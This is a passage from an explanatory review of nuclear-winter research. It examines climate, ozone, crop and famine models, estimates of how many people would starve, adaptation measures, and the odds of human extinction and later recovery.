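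The effect of the January start may be real, however. The winter sun over Russia and the northern United States is weak, so soot rises slowly and rain has longer to remove it. Robock's ModelE runs began in May. Cheung and colleagues note that the season made little difference in the 5 Tg WACCM simulations, but that the soot in those runs started over the sunnier subtropics. A US-Russian war in winter might therefore affect the climate considerably less than the same war in late spring. Running CanESM5 with a May start, and WACCM with 20 Tg in January, would show how much of the gap comes from the season. Until those runs are done, the share of soot that survives the first year could plausibly be from under a third to over two-thirds.

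### Particle size, organic matter and starting height

Even for the standard 5 Tg case, soot lifetimes range from 2–3 years in E3SM, a US Department of Energy model, to more than 8 years in WACCM. Particle size explains some of this kind of spread, since larger particles sink faster. But when Robock and colleagues tripled the particle radius in the 150 Tg case, the lifetime fell only from 4.6 to 4.0 years.

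Most simulations leave out the organic material in smoke. The National Academies compare two simulations that added 15 Tg of organic particles to 5 Tg of soot. The loss of sunlight in the first year grew by about 20% in one and about 75% in the other. Organic material also makes particles clump together, which can bring them down sooner. Simulations that include only soot may therefore underestimate how dark the first year would be and overestimate how long the darkness would last.

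The soot's starting height matters most when it is low. In a test of ModelE, Robock and colleagues placed 5 Tg of soot about 1 to 2.5 kilometres above sea level. Rain removed half of it within 15 days, but the other half rose into the stratosphere. This seems to overstate how much soot would rise, given that the Kuwaiti smoke never got above 6 kilometres. The test put all the soot into one or more very large boxes, whereas real plumes thin out as they mix with clean air. Robock and colleagues acknowledge that boxes hundreds of kilometres wide may represent this badly, though they cite finer simulations in which very large plumes do rise.

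By contrast, when the Los Alamos group used the soot heights from its own fire simulation, the effects on global temperature were small and lasted no more than five years, according to *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*.

The height of the soot also affects the kind of damage it does. Soot in the upper troposphere warms the air there and stops moist air from rising, so rain can fail even without much cooling. Soot high in the stratosphere has an effect more like dimming the sun. Michael MacCracken suggested that this was why rainfall fell by only a tenth in the 5 Tg simulation, and Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) accepted the explanation as reasonable in their *Interactive comment on "Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts"*. The Canadian runs, which had a warm but dry first summer, also fit this explanation.

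The University of Exeter's *Nuclear war at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a 2026 study with a British climate model, in which the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, Russia by about 5 °C and the United States by about 4 °C. The abstract of its preprint, *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, specifies 5 Tg of soot released into the stratosphere, so the simulation does not test whether soot would rise that high. The study is useful as a test in another independent model, but it is a weak forecast for a war on that border, because 5 Tg is the high estimate for burning 100 dense South Asian city districts.

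### Ozone and ultraviolet light

The heated stratosphere also loses ozone. Estimates of the worldwide loss from a war that injects 5 Tg of soot have ranged from 12 to 40%. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier work. Mills and colleagues calculated a loss of 20 to 25% in 2014, and Bardeen and colleagues calculated a loss of about 25% in 2021, with recovery taking about 12 years.

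The highest estimate comes from including the chlorine and bromine that burning cities would release, and their reactions on smoke particles. Yook (2026) reports a 40% ozone loss within the first year. The simulated loss exceeded 80% over the Arctic and reached about 50% over the northern mid-latitudes. Smoke from the Australian fires provides a rough check. The fires put about 1 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere and destroyed 3 to 5% of the ozone over the southern mid-latitudes. Scaling this up, the National Academies consider a mid-latitude loss of 10 to 25% plausible for 5 Tg, and more if the smoke is sootier and lasts longer. The simulated 50% loss is well above that range, though wildfire smoke contains less soot and presumably less chlorine than smoke from a burning city.

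The location of a war also affects the damage. Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion*, found that 5 Tg of soot from a war between India and Pakistan would destroy about 12% of the world's ozone, roughly as much as 16 Tg from a war between the United States and Russia. A likely reason is that stronger sunlight at low latitudes lifts soot faster. Soot mass alone can therefore understate the harm from a small war in the subtropics.

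Ozone loss lets more ultraviolet light through, but soot blocks some of it. After a 5 Tg war, the ozone loss has the larger effect. Mills and colleagues calculated that the summer ultraviolet index, a measure of how fast sunlight damages skin, would rise by 30 to 80% in the mid-latitudes. After a 150 Tg war, soot keeps ultraviolet levels down for the first several years. The soot then thins while ozone is still depleted, with global losses peaking at about 75%. In years 6 to 10, the index exceeds 35 in the tropics, where the World Health Organization's threshold for "extreme" is 11.

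Xu and colleagues used these results to estimate 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths from skin cancer in the 10 to 15 years after a 5 Tg war, and up to 75,000 over the following century. For the 150 Tg war, they estimate about 8,500 *fewer* deaths in the first 15 years, because of the early darkness. They use the world population in 2000, leave out deaths from the war and from famine, and assume that people spend as much time outdoors as before. These assumptions are unrealistic after a large war, but skin cancer deaths would be far too few to threaten humanity even if the estimates were ten times too low. Xu and colleagues do not quantify damage to crops, plankton and other life, which is a more serious possibility.

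### How the ocean prolongs the cold

Land responds to lost sunlight within weeks, because only the top metre or two of soil has to cool. The well-mixed upper layer of the ocean has the heat capacity of about 70 metres of seawater and takes roughly a decade to adjust. The ocean therefore slows the cooling at first but stays cold after the sky has cleared. In the 5 Tg WACCM simulation, the top 100 metres of the ocean cooled by up to 0.6 °C and stayed cold for at least a decade, while the deep ocean was still cooling after 25 years. Arctic sea ice grew by 10 to 25% and Antarctic sea ice by 20 to 75%, and the extra ice reflected more sunlight.

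In the 150 Tg case, the ocean surface took decades to recover, and the deep ocean would need centuries. Some researchers have compared this to a small ice age. The National Academies see no evidence, in any run up to 150 Tg, of self-reinforcing ice growth that keeps the whole planet cold for decades or centuries. They also point out that every detailed study of ocean circulation after a nuclear war has used a version of the same model.

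## Crop and food-supply models: how many would starve

To estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war, researchers run several models in sequence. A climate model predicts the weather, a crop model estimates harvests from that weather, and an accounting model converts the harvests into food per person. How many people would then die depends less on biology than on whether countries trade, what they do with their livestock and who gets to eat.

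### From weather to harvest

A crop model grows simulated plants day by day at thousands of points on a map. For each day it calculates how much light the leaves absorb, how much water the roots can find and how much closer the plant has come to ripening. Ripening depends mostly on accumulated warmth, or the heat sum:

$$H = \sum_{\text{days}} \max(0,\ T - T_{\text{base}})$$

Here *T* is the day's average temperature and *T*<sub>base</sub> is the temperature below which the crop stops developing. The grain ripens when *H* reaches a total that depends on the variety. Suppose a maize variety needs a heat sum of 1,600 degree-days above a base of 8 °C. In a season that averages 20 °C, it gains 12 degree-days a day and ripens in 133 days. If the season is 3 °C colder, it gains only 9 a day and needs 178 days, by which time winter may have begun.

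Dim light and dry soil reduce a harvest gradually, but if cooling keeps a crop from ripening before winter, the farmer may lose all of it. The same cooling does much less harm in the tropics, where winter doesn't cut the growing season short.

### A 5 Tg war, with trade and food stocks

Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues (2020), in *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security*, ran six crop models for a war between India and Pakistan that injects 5 Tg of soot. They applied the monthly changes in temperature, rain and light from climate simulations to the real weather of 1981 to 2009. This let them test each year after the war under 29 years of weather, both good and bad for farming.

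Over the first five years, land was on average 1.8 °C colder, and the world outside India and Pakistan harvested 11% fewer calories of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. The fourth year was the worst, with a loss of 12.4%. The largest shortfall on record since 1961 is 4.6%, in 2012, so the loss would be 2.7 times as large. (The paper's abstract gives the ratio as four, which does not fit these figures.)

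The losses were concentrated in the north. Maize production fell by 48% in Russia and 17.5% in the United States and Canada, but by only 6% in China and East Asia. Rice, which grows mostly at low latitudes, fell by about 3% worldwide. When the researchers changed one factor at a time, cold alone reduced world maize production by 5.0%, weaker sunlight by 3.7% and less rain by 2.5%. The six models gave similar results for maize and soybeans. For wheat, the estimated loss in the worst year ranged from 3 to 30%, partly because the models simulate frost and winter cold differently.

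The researchers then fed the maize and wheat losses into a model of world trade in which each country first draws on its reserves, then adjusts its imports and exports, and finally eats less. World reserves of the two crops started at 2.4 months' supply, which covered almost all of the first year's shortfall, so consumption fell by only 1.2%. By the fourth year, 132 of 153 countries had used up their reserves, and world consumption was down 13%.

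Consumption fell most in countries that import much of their grain, even where the local harvest held up. In the United States, production fell by more than 18% but consumption by less than 3%, because the country could stop exporting. Somalia lost 92% of its wheat and Rwanda 75%. These figures overstate the loss of food, since people in the model cannot replace one grain with another. Jägermeyr and colleagues did not estimate deaths, but they found that 1.3 billion people live in countries that would lose more than a fifth of their maize and wheat.

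### Larger wars, and the estimate of 5 billion deaths

Lili Xia of Rutgers University, Alan Robock and colleagues extended the analysis to larger wars in a 2022 *Nature Food* study, the source of the widely quoted estimate that more than 5 billion people could die. They used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model to simulate the effects of six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg. Calories from the main crops fell by 7% over the first five years with 5 Tg and by up to 50% with 47 Tg. With 150 Tg, they were down about 90% three to four years after the war. Fishing could not make up the difference, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

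Xia and colleagues made several more assumptions to estimate deaths from harvests. They used the four simulated crops to represent all crops. They assumed that people eat all stored food in the first year, and they counted the food available in the second. They also assumed that countries stop trading food, that half of the grain that would have gone to livestock goes to people instead, and that households still waste about 20% of their food, as they did in 2010.

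Finally, each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough for an underweight person to keep working. Everyone else gets nothing and dies. In simplified form, the number of people without food in a country is

$$U = N \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{1911}\right)$$

where *N* is the population and *K* the food available per person in kilocalories a day. If *K* is above 1,911, nobody starves.

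The table gives the published results, which use the 2010 population of 6.7 billion. The last column applies the same formula to the whole world, as if trade carried food wherever people needed it. This calculation uses the study's figures for global food supply and the 2010 average intake of about 2,310 kilocalories.

| Soot | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | Without food, no trade | Without food, unrestricted trade |
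|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | none |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | none |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | almost none |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 0.9 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 4.8 billion |

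The two largest modeled wars use more weapons than seem likely today. In the 47 Tg case, India and Pakistan use 500 weapons, but they have about 360 warheads between them. In the 150 Tg case, 4,400 weapons, more than are now deployed worldwide, hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain.

Adding the direct deaths to the famine deaths would overstate the total, because Xia and colleagues did not subtract the people killed in the war from the population that needs food. Even in the 150 Tg case, about 1.4 billion people would have enough to eat at the end of the second year, but they would then face the worst harvests, in years three and four.

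### How one assumption changes the count

Trade makes the largest difference in the small and medium cases. With 27 Tg of soot, the number of people who starve falls from 1.4 billion to almost none if food can move freely, because the world still grows nearly enough for everyone. With 150 Tg, free trade saves only about half a billion of the 5.3 billion who would otherwise starve, because there is too little food to trade.

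The figure of 255 million people for the smallest war, the 5 Tg case, mainly reflects the assumption that food trade stops. Xia and colleagues calculate that a complete halt in trade would leave 5.2% of the world, or about 350 million people, without food even with normal 2010 harvests and no war. The war figure is lower because it assumes that people eat half of the animal feed. It is therefore a poor measure of how many people the cold itself would kill.

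The number of people who go without food also depends on how much animal feed people eat and how much food households waste. With 47 Tg and unrestricted trade, the number is 1.6 billion. It would be about 2.6 billion if farmers kept feeding livestock as they do now, and about 0.3 billion if people ate half of the feed and stopped wasting food at home. Xia and colleagues found that there would be enough for everyone if people ate all of the feed, wasted nothing and shared the food equally across the world.

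No such combination prevents mass starvation in the 150 Tg case. Eliminating household waste lowers the published number of people who would starve only from 5.3 to 5.1 billion. With unrestricted trade as well, about 4.4 billion would still starve.

The amount of soot is the other large uncertainty, and the estimate of 5 billion deaths assumes the upper-limit figure of 150 Tg. All six cases also use the same climate model, WACCM, which adds to the uncertainty. If the much weaker cooling in the Canadian simulations is right, the harvest losses from a 27 Tg war could be much closer to those in the 5 Tg case.

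### Ultraviolet damage and the time to recover

In *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (2025), Yuning Shi, Armen Kemanian and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University simulated maize production in six soot scenarios, using a different crop model from Xia's. Annual production fell by 7% with 5 Tg of soot and by 80% with 150 Tg, and took 7 to 12 years to recover. These losses are fairly close to Xia's, which suggests that the death toll depends less on the choice of crop model than on assumptions about trade and food use. But both teams simulated much the same set of wars, and maize is only one crop.

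Damage from ultraviolet light, the new element, could cut maize production by another 7%. *Simulating the unthinkable*, a Penn State news release by Mulhollem, adds this to the 80% and gives 87% as the worst case. The addition is doubtful because ultraviolet damage peaks six to eight years after the war, well after the worst of the cold. It would more likely delay the recovery than deepen the worst year.

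Shi and colleagues also modeled farmers switching to faster-ripening varieties, which raised production by 10% over the recovery period compared with no adaptation. In a year when the harvest is a fifth of normal, 10% more maize adds only 2% of a normal harvest. Farmers would also need the right seed, which might be in short supply. The team proposes stockpiling "agricultural resilience kits" with seed chosen for each region, but Shi thinks countries are unlikely to plan for this together.

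### How much adaptation could help

Xia and colleagues left out most of what farmers and governments might do in response. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit research group, has tried to estimate how much such measures could help. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) models the food supply month by month for ten years after a war that injects 150 Tg of soot. The percentages below are the share of the world's population that could get 2,100 kilocalories a day when food is scarcest. Each row adds a measure to those above it.

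| Measures | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste; people eat some animal feed and biofuel crops | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stored food for the coldest years | 37% | – |
| People's needs come before animal feed and biofuel | 51% | 69% |
| New food sources and cold-tolerant crops | 68% | 109% |

The 15% in the first row is close to the 19% that Xia and colleagues find under similar assumptions, so the two models give broadly similar results for a world in which nobody adapts. Without trade, ordinary measures such as rationing raise the share by 36 percentage points, about twice as much as the new foods add. With trade, the new foods add 40 points and bring the total above what everyone needs.

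Rivers and colleagues call these new sources "resilient foods" because they depend less on the present climate. They include seaweed, which would need much larger farms in different waters; sugar made from wood and other plant fibre in converted paper mills; and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The plan also includes 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses, an area nearly the size of Mexico. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2022) analysed possible diets and found no life-threatening deficiencies if enough of these foods were available.

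A more conventional response is to change which crops grow where. With 150 Tg of soot, equatorial regions would average around 15 °C, similar to summers in the northern parts of the former Soviet Union, where farmers grew potatoes, rutabagas and fodder beet. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) estimates that relocation could roughly double food production in the worst years. If production would otherwise be down 90%, doubling it would bring it to only a fifth of normal, though that could keep hundreds of millions more people alive.

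Some countries would have enough land to feed themselves if they planted the right crops in time. In New Zealand, the frost-resistant crops that farmers grow now would supply only 29% of the population's energy needs in a severe nuclear winter, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* (2023). But wheat and carrots grown on 38% of the country's cropland could provide a reduced but plausibly acceptable diet.

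### Whether a war would leave the conditions for adapting

Rivers and colleagues describe their analysis as a best case. It assumes that countries trade fertiliser and seed even where they no longer trade food, that banks and currencies still work, and that water pipes do not freeze. It leaves out continued fighting, riots, hoarding and migration. The researchers therefore treat the percentages as an upper limit on how many people would survive the famine.

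The model assumes that households and shops would waste less food because prices would triple. But many poor people could not afford food at those prices, and the model still counts them as fed.

ALLFED researchers have themselves made the strongest case that a war could destroy the means of adapting to it. Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024), in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*, find that a war between major powers could break supply chains and collapse industry worldwide, which would severely limit any response to a nuclear winter. Gas-fed protein and wood sugar are especially vulnerable because they need factories, electricity and spare parts. Many of the world's paper mills are also in countries attacked in the 150 Tg scenario, including the United States, China, Japan and Germany.

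Trade could fail even if every government wanted it to continue. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, modelled trade in wheat, maize, soybeans and rice after a war that injects 37 Tg of soot. Most countries lost 50 to 100% of their imports, mainly because harvests collapsed in the countries that export the most. Most countries lost 25 to 50% in a second scenario, a worldwide infrastructure failure that reduces yields by a similar amount but spreads the losses more evenly. The unrestricted trade in the death-count table above is therefore a theoretical limit, because it would require countries with food to export much more than they do now, and some of them to start exporting.

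Food distribution within a country can also fail. Robock told the NZ Herald that New Zealand would have just enough food for everybody if people cooperated and shared it evenly. But the country imports its fuel, so it could not transport much of the food.

These objections apply to some measures more than others. Eating animal feed requires little industry, and farmers have responded to crop failure in a similar way before. After the Tambora eruption, farmers in New England sold livestock they could not feed, and people ate fish they had previously considered unpalatable. Countries far from the fighting could also ration food and plant potatoes, though they would have less fertiliser and fuel. For a 150 Tg winter, it is reasonable to expect a figure well above the 15% with no adaptation and well below the 109% with every measure and full trade, but the models give little basis for choosing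 a number between them.

### Testing the crop models

Most crop models were built for today's climate or a warmer one, and no one has calibrated them to the light levels of a nuclear winter. The overview *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* reports that Penn State and ALLFED researchers are growing plants in chambers that reproduce such conditions. These experiments will supply only a first data point, and the overview recommends small field trials as the next step.

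Xia's crop model could understate or overstate crop losses. It leaves out killing frosts, ultraviolet damage and the loss of pollinators, and it assumes that irrigated fields always have enough water. For 5 Tg, it also gives a smaller loss than the average of Jägermeyr's six models. But it keeps all cropland where it is now, so farmers cannot move to warmer areas.

The largest attempt to reduce this uncertainty is ANFOS, a project led by Christian Folberth at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. It brings together crop-modelling teams from several countries to simulate the same range of soot amounts. Unlike the 2020 comparison, which covered only 5 Tg of soot, it will include more severe winters, changes in planting dates and crops, and shortages of fertiliser, seed and labour.

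The project's working hypotheses are that adaptation can help only to a limited extent and that broken supply chains could make even a mild nuclear winter much worse. As of November 2026, it had listed no results from the crop models that would test them. Its researchers had presented related work on trade, including a 2026 conference paper by Kiparisov and Folberth that models how food crises spread when supply networks break up.

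### Who gets the food

Crop models can estimate how much food would grow, and trade models can identify which countries depend most on imports. Neither can predict whether governments would ban exports, whether farmers would sell their grain or whether armies would seize it. Past harvest failures give some guidance. In 2010, wheat harvests fell by 33% in Russia, 19% in Ukraine and 14% in Canada, and Jägermeyr and colleagues note that even shocks of this size often come with jumps in food prices. Food is already distributed so unequally that between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished in 2020, although farmers grew more than enough for everyone.

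The formula for deaths also assumes an unusual form of rationing, in which some people get exactly what they need and the others get nothing. With 47 Tg of soot, equal shares would give each person in the world about 1,460 kilocalories a day. People would lose weight on that amount, but it is more than the roughly 1,145 kilocalories an average body uses at rest. Equal sharing could therefore keep alive, at least for a time, many of the 1.6 billion people the formula counts as dead.

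With 150 Tg of soot, equal shares would be about 530 kilocalories a day, and nearly everyone would starve if food continued to be shared equally. People would survive mainly where food was more plentiful, for example in Australia or New Zealand, which Xia and colleagues expect would also attract refugees from hungrier countries. As the population fell, each harvest would feed a larger share of those still alive. Neither Xia's model nor ALLFED's includes this effect, so their percentages are not forecasts of how many people would be alive when the sunlight returned.

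## Could a nuclear winter kill everyone? Studies of survival and recovery

Even under the famine estimate of more than 5 billion deaths, over a billion people would survive. Researchers have done some work on whether anyone would live through the winter and its aftermath, but very little on whether survivors could ever rebuild an industrial civilisation.

### Islands that could feed themselves

The best places to survive are probably in the Southern Hemisphere, where no country has nuclear weapons and the sea limits the cooling. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a severe nuclear winter could cool New Zealand by up to 5 °C, far less than it would cool the northern continents.

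New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson (2022) looked for island nations that could feed themselves without imports. They reduced the current food production of each of 38 islands by the losses in Xia's crop simulations. They counted an island as self-sufficient if at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day remained. With 150 Tg of soot, five islands met this threshold: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

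| Food produced (kilocalories per person per day) | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 12,938 | 9,569 |
| With 5 Tg of soot | 12,989 | 9,349 |
| With 27 Tg | 11,463 | 7,837 |
| With 150 Tg | 9,483 | 4,000 |
| Extra people it could feed with 150 Tg | 85 million | 4 million |

These figures come from a preprint, and the published paper revised some of them slightly. The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023) gives New Zealand's worst-case loss as 61% instead of 58%, which would still leave about 3,700 kilocalories. Xia's crop model may underestimate the losses, so the margins matter more than the exact values. Australia's production could fall by another three-quarters before it dropped below the threshold.

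Shortages of fuel and machinery are a bigger worry than the climate. New Zealand imports all its refined fuel and cannot make many of the spare parts for its farm and food-processing machines, according to a University of Otago (2023) news release on the study. Most of the food it exports is dairy, which needs daily truck collections and large factories. Frost-resistant crops are easier to handle than dairy, but current production would fall 26% short of feeding the population even if the war caused no cooling.

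Boyd and Wilson think New Zealand could therefore slide back to something like an 18th-century farming society, which would be a disaster for New Zealanders but not extinction.

Survival does not depend on these two countries alone. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on which regions could best withstand global catastrophes. Australia came out strongest, although its alliance with the United States might make it a target. The literature on nuclear winter also points to equatorial regions, southern Africa and parts of South America.

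### How few survivors would be enough

In research funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) assumed a death toll and asked whether the survivors would die out within about a generation. In her nuclear winter case, 90% of people die and 800 million survive. She considers extinction very unlikely in that case. In a harsher case, nuclear and biological weapons together kill 99.99% of people and leave 800,000 alive, and she still considers extinction fairly unlikely.

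Her main reason is that survivors would have time to learn. Leftover food and supplies could last them from about a year to a decade or more, and between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers. She expects survivors to need unusual food sources for a decade at most. That may be optimistic, since temperatures in one 150 Tg simulation were still 4 °C below normal after ten years.

The number of people needed to repopulate the Earth is also small. Rodriguez uses a figure of 100 to 1,000, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

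The Franklin expedition is evidence against easy optimism about survival. More than 100 of its members died in the Arctic, where Inuit hunters had lived for centuries, because they did not know how to hunt there. Many city-dwellers would be just as helpless after a collapse. But humanity would die out only if every group failed, including the farmers and fishers who already knew how to produce food.

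Rodriguez illustrates this with a simple calculation. If there are *n* separate groups of survivors, and each has a probability *p* of dying out, then

$$P(\text{extinction}) = p^n$$

Suppose 800,000 people live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 10,000, each with the same 99% chance, the chance that every group dies out rises to 45%, though a 99% failure rate is much harder to believe for a group that large.

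The formula holds only if the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is also a probability *c* that a single cause kills every group, the result becomes

$$P(\text{extinction}) = c + (1 - c)\,p^n$$

If *c* is 1%, the risk of extinction is at least 1%, no matter how many groups there are. Being scattered protects humanity against local droughts, epidemics and feuds, but not against a harm that reaches everyone. Anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct therefore has to identify such a harm or explain why the survivors would not be scattered.

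### Luke Oman's estimate

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and a war that kills 99%. But hardly anyone had estimated how likely a nuclear war was to kill everyone. In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, asked Luke Oman, one of the modellers behind the 2007 simulations, and published his answers in *Nuclear winter and human extinction*.

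Oman put the probability that nobody would survive the 150 Tg scenario at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The estimate takes the soot as given, so it does not depend on how likely the war is or on how much soot would rise. This makes it more informative than a low estimate from someone who doubts that the cooling would happen.

He based it mainly on the eruption of Toba, in Indonesia, about 70,000 years ago, which he thought might have changed the climate by a similar amount and for a similar time. Humans survived it, though perhaps only in small numbers, and their ancestors had presumably survived many eruptions of that size. He expected survivors of a nuclear war to live on fish and poorer harvests, with little or no fertiliser or fuel.

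Oman treated the Southern Hemisphere as the deciding factor. He gave the north a 20–30% chance of a climate materially worse than after Toba, and the south about 1–5%. If nearly all the extinction risk comes from cases where the south's climate gets that bad, his figures imply that the chance of extinction in those cases is still no more than about 1%.

The geological record supports a low probability, but not one as low as Oman's. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a Cambridge review of possible causes, cites an estimate that eruptions like Toba happen once every 60,000 to 6 million years. Over 20 million years, that means between 3 and about 330 eruptions. By a standard rule of thumb, surviving all 330 would suggest a roughly 1 in 300 risk of extinction from the next one, but if there were only three, surviving them would be only weak evidence about the risk. Getting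 down to 1 in 10,000 also requires judging that modern humans are much harder to wipe out than their ancestors. That is plausible, given their greater numbers and what they can make, but nobody has measured it.

The Toba comparison also depends on how much the eruption cooled the world. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that newer evidence makes a near-extinction at that time unlikely, which is reassuring if Toba cooled the world as much as a nuclear winter would. If the cooling was much weaker, people's survival then is weak evidence that they would survive a nuclear winter. Oman already knew of studies pointing to weaker cooling, and said he would have to raise his estimate significantly if a mild Toba had caused a population crash.

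He also said that he had never made such an estimate before and might be wrong. Two colleagues answered the same question with "very close to 0" and "very low probability". The answers agree somewhat in direction, but they come from only three people.

### Could several harms together kill everyone?

The biologists who raised the possibility of extinction in 1983 considered the combined effects of cold, darkness, radiation and social collapse. These combined effects are still the basis of the most serious argument that nuclear war could cause extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but notes that some past mass extinctions probably became so severe because several stresses reinforced one another.

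#### Blast and fallout

Jeffrey Ladish, who puts the risk of extinction from a full-scale nuclear war below 1%, calculated whether the weapons could kill everyone without changing the climate. He assumed that 14,000 warheads, roughly the world total when he wrote, would each yield one megaton and destroy 155 square kilometres. Together they would destroy about 2.2 million square kilometres, which he compared with 10.2 million square kilometres of urban land.

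The second figure is wrong because it is 2% of the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Two per cent of the land is about 3 million square kilometres. Ladish's conclusion still holds, because he deliberately assumed weapons about ten times as powerful as the likely average, and no nuclear-armed state plans to bomb every city in the world.

The mistake matters more for fallout. Ladish calculates that the same warheads, all exploding at ground level, could spread lethal fallout over 112 million square kilometres, about three-quarters of the world's land. With today's 12,187 warheads and a more realistic average of 100 kilotons, the area shrinks to about 10 million square kilometres, or 7% of the land. Rodriguez gets a similar share, 7.5% of the land in the Northern Hemisphere, by scaling down a 1983 estimate.

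Fallout on that scale could kill an enormous number of people, because most of humanity lives on a small part of the land. But it would fall mainly near and downwind of the targets, and most of it would decay to survivable levels within weeks. Damaged nuclear power stations could contaminate more land for longer, but an accident the size of Chernobyl would affect only about 2% of an area the size of Australia, which has one reactor. Radiation would therefore do the least harm where people were most likely to survive the cold.

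#### Ozone loss

Ultraviolet light could more plausibly harm everyone. In the 150 Tg simulations, it becomes extreme in the tropics six to ten years after the war, when farmers might be starting to recover. Jehn and colleagues say its intensity is still disputed.

People can protect themselves from the extra ultraviolet light by covering their skin and working early or late in the day. Crops would be exposed, but the estimated damage to maize is much smaller than the damage from cold. The effect on plankton and fish is a larger unknown. Oman expected fishing to be a main source of food, but catches would probably fall in most regions even without the extra ultraviolet light. Ozone loss could make life harder for every group of survivors at once, but nobody has shown how it would kill them all.

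#### Disease

Hungry refugees in crowded camps would be very vulnerable to epidemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. But there were survivors across both continents, and a natural disease would spread more slowly after a nuclear war because travel would collapse.

Engineered pathogens are more dangerous, because an attacker could release them in many places before travel stopped. Rodriguez's 99.99% case includes biological weapons for this reason. But most of the additional deaths in such a war would come from the pathogen, so the case is weak evidence that nuclear winter itself could cause extinction.

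#### Fighting among survivors

Rodriguez expects violent competition for food after a collapse, but thinks it would mostly stop once the population had fallen to a number the remaining food could support. A conflict that killed as many people as the Second World War, about 75 million, would kill less than a tenth of the 800 million survivors in her nuclear winter case.

She worries more that nearly everyone left alive could crowd into one habitable region, such as part of Australia, and that one side could then use nuclear weapons there. The survivors would no longer form separate groups, so the calculation above would not apply. So many refugees could also arrive that sharing food equally would starve everyone. In Australia, this would require more than 85 million people to cross the sea after a war that had wrecked many of the world's ports. Both outcomes are possible, but only if people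 first became unable to survive almost everywhere else.

#### Larger arsenals

All these estimates assume arsenals of roughly today's size. Shulman thinks the chance that nuclear weapons alone will directly cause extinction by 2100 is well below 0.1%, but he warns that a new arms race could change that. He calculates that if the United States and China spent as large a share of their economies on weapons as in the 1950s, each could build more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles. With several warheads on each, the total could reach millions after a decade or so. Growth driven by AI and robotics could push the numbers even higher.

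Oman pointed out that soot would not increase in proportion to the number of weapons, because the number of cities to burn is limited. He thought that whether the war involved the Southern Hemisphere would matter more than how many weapons were used. A war that also burned the cities of Australia, South America and southern Africa would remove much of the protection that the arguments for survival rely on.

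#### Effects nobody has thought of

Ladish notes that scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the 1980s, decades after the first nuclear explosions. They could have missed something else. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance of another overlooked effect that would kill everyone, the total risk is at least ten times Oman's higher figure. "Well below 1%" is therefore much easier to defend than "1 in 100,000", even though no known harm is a convincing route to extinction.

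### Whether the survivors could rebuild

The philosopher Toby Ord has written that it is hard to see why New Zealand would not keep most of its technology and institutions. Boyd and Wilson disagree because modern industry depends on imported fuel, parts and materials. They consider extinction unlikely but an existential catastrophe possible, since people could survive on an island without being able to restart a global industrial civilisation.

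#### Lost knowledge

In 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez also wrote a draft on recovery, which she later posted with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She assumed survivors had been reduced to hunting and gathering. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, so she expects people would take it up again. She is less sure they would industrialize again, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once.

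Survivors would have advantages that earlier societies lacked, including books, abandoned machines to copy, and the knowledge that aircraft and power stations are possible. Much would depend on whether the remaining engineers and mechanics passed on their practical skills before they died. Rodriguez's best guess is that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range extends to 33,000 years.

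She then estimates the chance that humanity would last long enough to recover. The long survival of the human genus suggests a natural extinction risk of no more than about 1 in 870,000 per year. Over *T* years, the chance of avoiding natural extinction is

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{1}{870{,}000}\right)^T$$

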